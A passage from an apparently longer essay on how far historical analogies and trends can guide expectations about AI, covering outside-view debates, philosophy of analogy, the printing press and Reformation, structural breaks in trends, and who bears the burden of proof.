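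The anthropic shadow matters even less for disasters that leave survivors. If people survive nine times in ten, the factor in the volcano example falls from 5.5 to 1.06. Most failures that would count against step 5 leave survivors. When states collapsed around the eastern Mediterranean in about 1200 BCE, many people survived, and archaeologists can study what happened.

A more ordinary selection effect remains, because failed societies tend to leave fewer records than successful ones. Spanish priests burned Maya books in the sixteenth century, and only four are known to survive. A historian who learns about past upheavals mainly from the archives of London and Madrid will read about many institutions that coped. Researchers can correct for this by digging up abandoned cities or collecting the accounts of conquered peoples, but they could never do this for a species that had died out.

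### The outside view

People who argue from history often say that they are taking the outside view, an idea that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Dan Lovallo introduced in 1993. Kahneman had once worked with a team writing a school textbook, whose members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that many similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. He had not considered this in his own estimate, and the book took eight years. The team had taken an inside view, based on its own plans. An outside view, based on the record of similar teams, would have given a much better forecast.

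Hanson took an outside view of AI in 2008 and warned that people would make excuses for treating AI as an exception, partly because detailed arguments let them show off what they know. Investors in the late 1990s also had reasons why the old rules did not apply to internet companies.

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) replied that the evidence for the outside view came from much easier problems. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about earlier essays, they said they had finished those one day early too. The past was a good guide because the new essay was as similar to the old ones as they were to each other. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from the same barrel. He doesn't think farming, industry and self-improving AI are similar enough to each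 other for the same reasoning to work.

Yudkowsky also complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side argues from the comparison it favours. One blogger had grouped the singularity with prophecies of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson grouped it with the transitions to farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would compare it to the origin of life and the point at which human design began to do what evolution had done before. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that their comparison was right. He preferred to reason about cause and effect, even if that gave only vague predictions.

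Hanson answered that it was unfair to accuse him of trying to end the conversation, since he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments. He saw the inside and outside views as two ends of a scale. He cared whether a concept had a good record of use, and he doubted that "intelligence" and "self-improving" had one. This seems a reasonable objection to Yudkowsky's alternative, because an argument about causes can also go wrong, and a long one can go wrong at any step. But two transitions are still a small sample. Both men had little evidence, and each showed this more clearly about the other's argument than about his own.

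In *Taboo “Outside View”*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2021) proposed dropping the term "outside view" because people were using it for so many different things. He had heard it used for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. People were crediting several other methods with a reputation that reference-class forecasting had earned. He suggested that they name the specific method they were using, and call a comparison an analogy when it rests on a few loosely similar cases.

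One reviewer thought this went too far, since people misuse plenty of useful words. He or she suggested asking what someone means by the term instead. Kokotajlo called that sensible but stood by his proposal. Another reader kept the distinction because it was useful for separating arguments based on patterns from arguments about mechanisms.

When someone argues from history, it helps to ask which method they are using. "AI is like electricity" is an analogy, and "World output has kept growing for 200 years" is a trend. "Past alarms about technology were nearly always exaggerated" uses a large reference class, but most of the technologies in it were never as powerful as AI might become. Any of these may be good evidence, but the example of the students and their essays doesn't show that it is.

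## When an analogy or a trend from the past can be trusted

A past case can be good evidence about a new one if the two are alike in the right ways. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shared with the electricity he studied in his laboratory. Both gave off light, moved in crooked lines, melted metal and killed animals. Pointed metal rods attracted laboratory electricity, so Franklin thought they might attract lightning too, and proposed an experiment to test this. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid reasoned the same way about the planets. Like Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons, so he thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that living things inhabited them.

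Franklin's argument and the argument for life on other planets have the same form. Each starts with two things that are alike in several respects and concludes that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. Franklin was right, but nobody has yet found life on another planet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, nobody has found an acceptable rule for telling good analogies from bad ones by their form.

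We can't judge an analogy by counting similarities either, because an extra similarity can weaken the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple organisms could live on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it is more like Antarctica now than it was then. Yet the argument is stronger for ancient Mars, because cold makes life harder.

### Likenesses that matter

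In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed writing the two cases in an analogy in columns and sorting their features into known likenesses, known differences and unknowns. The conclusion is always about one of the unknowns. Hesse thought the likenesses supported the conclusion only if they were causally connected, in the old case, to the feature being predicted. The analogy fails if a difference removes something essential to that connection. Scientists once treated heat as a fluid because it flows from hot places to cold ones. The comparison failed when experiments showed that heat can turn into mechanical work, since a fluid doesn't disappear when it is used.

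Paul Bartha, another philosopher, reduced the test to two questions in 2010. In the old case, are the similarities clearly connected to the feature we want to predict? And would any important difference stop the same connection from holding in the new case? The connection is often causal, but it doesn't have to be. Franklin didn't know why points attract electricity, but the correlation was strong enough to make his experiment worth trying.

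Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any general test can show which analogies to trust. He thinks facts about the new case justify an analogy, and that resemblance is mostly a convenient way to describe those facts. In 1610 Galileo saw bright points on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the sunlight. They grew and joined the lit area, as mountain peaks on Earth do at dawn, so he concluded that the Moon had mountains. Norton points out that Galileo could equally have compared the Moon to a face turning towards a lantern, with the tip of the nose lit first. Galileo's conclusion depended on the Moon's moving dark patches being shadows. Resemblance alone can mislead, since the Moon also has dark plains that look like seas but contain no water.

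Norton advises anyone who doubts an analogy to learn more about the new case. For example, engineers use the friction of a fluid in a pipe, which is easy to measure, to estimate how fast the fluid loses heat. They have found by experiment that the estimate is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow and wrong for liquids. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Norton's approach gives little guidance when nobody knows the underlying facts. We are often in that position with future AI, so Bartha's questions are still useful for working out which facts to look for.

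### What printing did to Europe

Many people compare AI with the printing press, usually without saying which feature of printing they mean. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) ask whether the comparison is about the scale of copying, the damage to established authorities or the speed of cultural change. Each would suggest a different lesson for governments.

Johannes Gutenberg built his press in Mainz in about 1450. According to Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2012), by 1500, 60 of the 100 largest European cities had a press, and the press, together with cheaper paper and better ink, had cut the price of books by about 85 per cent. Fourie's *What is an Incunabulum?* puts output at about 20 million volumes in the first fifty years and almost 200 million in the following century. Martin Luther published his complaints against the Church in 1517, and within three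 years his writings had sold more than 300,000 copies.

The political consequences lasted much longer. German peasants rebelled in 1524, and in 1546 the emperor went to war with Protestant princes. A settlement in 1555 let most German rulers choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism, but France then had more than thirty years of religious civil war. The Thirty Years War, from 1618 to 1648, killed perhaps a fifth or more of the people in the German lands. It ended almost two centuries after Gutenberg's invention.

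Cities with presses were more likely to become Protestant, but they may also have been richer, more literate or more independent, and might have turned Protestant anyway. Rubin tried to separate these explanations by estimating the effect of having a press by 1500 using only the differences in press adoption that were explained by each city's distance from Mainz. Printers spread outwards from Mainz in rough circles, so nearby cities tended to get presses earlier for a reason unrelated to their religious views.

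| Year | Increase in the chance that a city was Protestant |
|---|---|
| 1530 | 52 percentage points |
| 1560 | 44 percentage points |
| 1600 | 29 percentage points |

The version Rubin published in 2014 gives at least 29 points for 1600. The effect probably shrank because presses became common everywhere and politics increasingly decided which cities stayed Protestant.

This is unusually good evidence for an event five hundred years ago, but the method works only if distance from Mainz affected religion through printing alone. Mainz was about 250 miles from Luther's Wittenberg, in the same divided empire, so cities near Mainz may have had other reasons to turn Protestant. Rubin controls for many differences between cities, but he can't control for all of them. Printing clearly wasn't enough to make a city Protestant, since Cologne, one of the first German printing centres, stayed Catholic,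 as did Venice, which printed more books than any other European city around 1500. The Church was also one of the printers' best early customers and used presses to produce indulgences, the certificates of forgiveness that Luther attacked.

Discontent with the Church was also much older than Gutenberg. Becker, Pfaff and Rubin (2016), in *Causes and Consequences of the Protestant Reformation*, describe how the Bohemian preacher Jan Hus made similar complaints a century before Luther and the Church burned him at the stake in 1415. Luther had a press to spread his views, but he also had the protection of Frederick the Wise, the ruler of Saxony. Frederick refused to send him to Rome, and the emperor was too weak to insist. Luther's choice of language also mattered. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, in *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire*, find that writing in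 German instead of Latin allowed many more people to read printed arguments and publish their own.

Qadri and colleagues would call the ability to print thousands of identical texts a structural consequence of the press, since a press can't work without making it possible. They call the division of the Church contingent, because it depended on translators, princes and other people who could have acted differently. This contingency fits the evidence from Cologne and Venice, and it means that nobody can infer a political upheaval from the technology alone, whether printing or AI.

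### What carries over to AI

Hesse's method gives the following comparison.

| | Printing | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Made it much cheaper to copy text | Makes it much cheaper to write text |
| Likeness | Let readers bypass the clergy | Lets users bypass teachers, doctors and other experts |
| Difference | Copied what people had written | Also writes, gives advice and takes actions |
| Difference | Hundreds of independent printers | A few companies run the most popular systems |
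| Difference | Took fifty years to reach most large cities | Took a few years to reach a billion people |
| Unknown | Helped divide the Church, and long wars followed | Nobody knows what the political effects will be |

The analogy with printing gives a reason to watch who controls AI systems, but not much reason to expect AI to break up established authorities. Printing did so by letting critics reach readers faster than the Church could stop them. The internet already lets critics do that, so AI adds less than the press did, although it makes arguments easier to write and translate. The small number of AI companies could even strengthen established authorities. A company can change what its chatbot tells every user overnight, and a government might be able to make it do so, whereas the Church could not change a pamphlet after someone had bought it. Models that people can download and keep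 limit this kind of control.

Printing is an imperfect guide to how language models will affect knowledge. It gave many readers the same text, which they could cite and check. In 1631 the royal printers in London left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery, and since every copy of the page had the same mistake, one careful reader could warn everyone else. A language model writes a new answer for each user. Qadri and colleagues argue that it blends its sources to do so, and that links added afterwards therefore cannot fully show where a claim came from. They consider this loss structural, but accept that others may disagree about which losses are structural. A system that only searched a fixed library and quoted from it would avoid much of the problem.

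AI may not leave societies as much time to adjust as printing did. Luther's protest came 67 years after the first press, but that delay had causes that AI doesn't share. Printers had to travel from city to city, build presses and find customers who could read, whereas AI companies reach people through phones they already own. Turning cheap books into a revolt also took a reformer and a friendly prince, and nobody can say how long something similar will take with AI, if it ever happens.

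Printing is an awkward precedent for the argument from history. European societies survived it, and later generations gained widespread literacy and, eventually, religious toleration. But the Catholic Church, the institution printing threatened most, never recovered its old position, and more than a century of religious wars came before the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. A reader in 1800 could fairly say that printing had turned out well, but a German villager in 1630 was living through the Thirty Years' War and could not.

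### Choosing a comparison

Printing is one of many analogies for AI. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas reviews them and their influence on policy in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He sorts 55 of them into five groups, according to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025). They include "critical strategic asset", "agent" and "our creation". The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* reports Maas's view that none of these terms is strictly right or wrong, but that the choice could determine what policy looks like. An official who thinks of AI as a strategic asset will probably consider export controls first, while one who thinks of it as a consumer product will consider safety standards and compensation.

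Hatz found that researchers use even loose comparisons with nuclear weapons to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn which policies would fail, and to show that governments once took very ambitious proposals seriously. For example, some researchers want to control advanced chips the way governments control uranium. Both are physical, and only a few suppliers can produce them. But the comparison also shows where the controls would fail. Chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and once someone has a copy of a trained model, they no longer need the chips that trained it.

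In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May set out a method for officials who have to choose quickly. Before anyone suggests a comparison, officials should list what is known, what is unclear and what is presumed. They should then list how each past case that comes to mind resembles the present one and how it differs. They should also find out how the problem developed, because very different situations can look alike at a single moment.

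One of Neustadt and May's main examples was the American response to swine flu in 1976. A soldier in New Jersey died of a virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. The government decided to vaccinate the whole country, and reached more than 40 million people before it stopped. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine probably caused several hundred cases of a rare form of paralysis. A doctor on one of the advisory committees, Russell Alexander, had asked what new information would make his colleagues change their minds. Neustadt and May thought officials should always ask this, because the answer shows which presumptions a decision depends on. Answering it in 1976 might have led the government to stockpile the vaccine and wait to see whether the virus spread.

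Neustadt and May picked their cases knowing how each had ended, which makes the mistakes look easier to avoid than they were. The 1976 case is still a useful contrast to the usual examples, because the people who overreacted were those who argued from history.

### Why trends stop

In 1912 the philosopher Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose owner feeds it every day until one day he wrings its neck. If the chicken used Laplace's rule, it would put the chance of being fed the next day at 99 per cent after 100 feedings. Its confidence would rise with each feeding and be highest on the morning it died. To foresee its death, the chicken would need to know why farmers feed chickens. The feeding even helps bring about the death, because it fattens the bird.

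Statisticians use the term structural break for a change in the process behind a trend. World population, for example, left the curve of the 1960 doomsday equation when families began to have fewer children. The speed at which processors carry out their basic steps also broke from its trend. It rose more than 700-fold between 1978 and 2004 but has less than doubled since. Until the early 2000s, each smaller transistor had needed less power, so engineers could run chips faster without overheating them. Then transistors became so small that they leaked current, and the power savings stopped. Past speeds alone could not have been used to predict this, but engineers who understood the leakage could predict it. Manufacturers responded by putting several processors on each chip, so computers kept improving in other ways.

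The economist Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976 that a trend may also fail because people rely on it. British records from 1861 to 1957 showed that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Many economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting a little more inflation. A simple version of the relationship shows what they had missed:

*i* = *e* + *b* × (*n* − *u*)

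Here *i* is inflation, *e* is the inflation people expect, *u* is unemployment, *n* is its normal level and *b* measures how strongly inflation responds. Suppose *n* is 5 per cent, *b* is 1 and people expect 2 per cent inflation. If the government holds unemployment at 4 per cent, inflation rises to 3 per cent. Workers and firms then expect 3 per cent and build it into their wages and prices, so inflation rises to 4 per cent the next year and 5 per cent the year after. To keep unemployment at 4 per cent, the government has to accept ever higher inflation. In 1975 American inflation and unemployment were both above 8 per cent.

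The argument from history has the same weakness when people use it to decide policy. A government that skips safety laws because the record is good changes the behaviour that helped produce that record. Predictions of rapid progress can affect behaviour too. Fisher and Severini warn that companies and countries that believe powerful AI is inevitable will race to build it first, which makes it more likely to arrive.

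Choosing a better curve rarely solves the problem. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that technology as a whole grows exponentially, while the forecaster Theodore Modis thinks such growth usually follows an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate is

*g* = *r* × (1 − *y*/*K*)

where *y* is the present level, *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the initial growth rate. When *y* is 5 per cent of the ceiling, growth is still 95 per cent as fast as on an exponential curve. Early data therefore can't reliably distinguish the two. Nor do they reliably show where the ceiling is. Fisher and Severini report that in 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to American internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent. It has since passed 90 per cent. Modis had said that the data might change his curve, but nothing in the early figures could have told him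 that cheap smartphones were coming.

A better approach is to find out what has sustained a trend and then ask whether AI changes that cause. Deaths from famine fell because officials could learn of failed harvests, transport food and pay for relief, and because fewer wars prevented them from doing so. AI doesn't obviously weaken those abilities, and it may improve harvest forecasts, so it seems reasonable to expect the lower death rates to continue wherever there is peace.

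A century of rising tax revenue from payrolls is weak evidence that governments would keep collecting as much if AI moved a large share of national income from workers to the owners of AI systems. Governments became able to collect so much partly because employers could deduct tax from wages. After such a shift, they would have to collect more from companies and investors, who can move profits abroad more easily. They might manage this with new taxes or international agreements.

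### Two opposite mistakes

"People worried before and it was fine" can be a good argument, but a fair count of past worries has to include the justified ones, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol, and consider whether things were fine because people worried. Before the year 2000, many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, and experts warned that they would fail when 1999 became 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some people now remember this as a false alarm, and others as a disaster that engineers prevented. Italy and South Korea prepared much less than the United States and also had few serious failures, so some of the spending was probably unnecessary. But engineers did find and fix many real faults, so the episode as a whole does not show that such warnings are groundless.

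For the argument to hold, its defenders would need to identify what protected people in the earlier cases and show that it will still work for AI. They would also need to say what they mean by "fine", and for whom.

The claim that "this time is different" deserves its bad reputation, but it has sometimes been true. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff used it as the title of a 2009 book on eight centuries of financial crises, in which lenders and investors repeatedly explained why the old rules no longer applied. Smallpox eradication is a case where the claim was true. When the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, nobody had ever eradicated a human disease. Campaigns against hookworm and yellow fever had failed, and the one against malaria was failing. Anyone judging by that record would have predicted another failure, but the last natural case of smallpox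 occurred in 1977.

The people who expected smallpox eradication to succeed had specific reasons. Yellow fever also infects monkeys, and mosquitoes spread malaria, but smallpox had no animal host. Its rash made patients easy to find, and a single dose of a vaccine that needed no refrigeration protected people for years. Each difference removed an obstacle that had defeated an earlier campaign. Someone who claims that AI is different has to name something that helped in earlier cases and that AI takes away.

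Both sides should also be able to answer Alexander's question, because someone who can't think of any event that would change their mind isn't really relying on historical evidence. An optimist might reconsider if regulators discovered a serious fault in a widely used AI system and could not get it fixed. A pessimist might reconsider if AI did most of the work in several large industries for some years while people could still find and correct its mistakes.

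### Who has to prove what

Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AI to transform society have to show that machine intelligence is possible and that we could recognise it, that history follows the same process over very long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. That is more than they need to show. AI could replace most human work even if progress slowed afterwards, and a forecast based on what present systems can do doesn't need a theory of all history.

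People who argue that AI will be manageable need to give evidence too, because they expect institutions to keep coping just as others expect AI to keep improving. Both are predictions that a past trend will continue, so neither side can treat continuity as the default and ask only the other for evidence. If both trends continued for long enough, institutions would have to cope with something far more capable than anything they have dealt with so far. Anyone who relies on either trend should be able to explain what sustains it.

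In practice, people have to act before anyone has proved anything, and the amount of evidence they need depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *F* be the cost of restricting something that turns out to be safe, and *M* the cost of failing to restrict something that turns out to be dangerous. If a restriction would prevent all the harm, it is worth imposing when the probability of danger is greater than

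*F*/(*F* + *M*)

When missing a danger and raising a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent. When missing a danger is nine times as harmful, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Governments already treat products differently for this kind of reason. A company has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but a furniture maker can usually sell a new chair unless someone shows that it is dangerous.

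The formula's weakness is that a large enough imagined disaster could justify almost any restriction. If *M* is a million times *F*, a probability of one in a million is enough, and nobody can estimate probabilities that small for an event without precedent. People who want a restriction therefore still need evidence that the danger is real, such as a known mechanism or a failure in a test. They also need to count everything that could be lost if they are wrong. American officials in 1976 said they would rather have a vaccine without an epidemic than an epidemic without a vaccine. They were thinking mainly of the money they might waste, and gave too little weight to the harm the vaccine might do.
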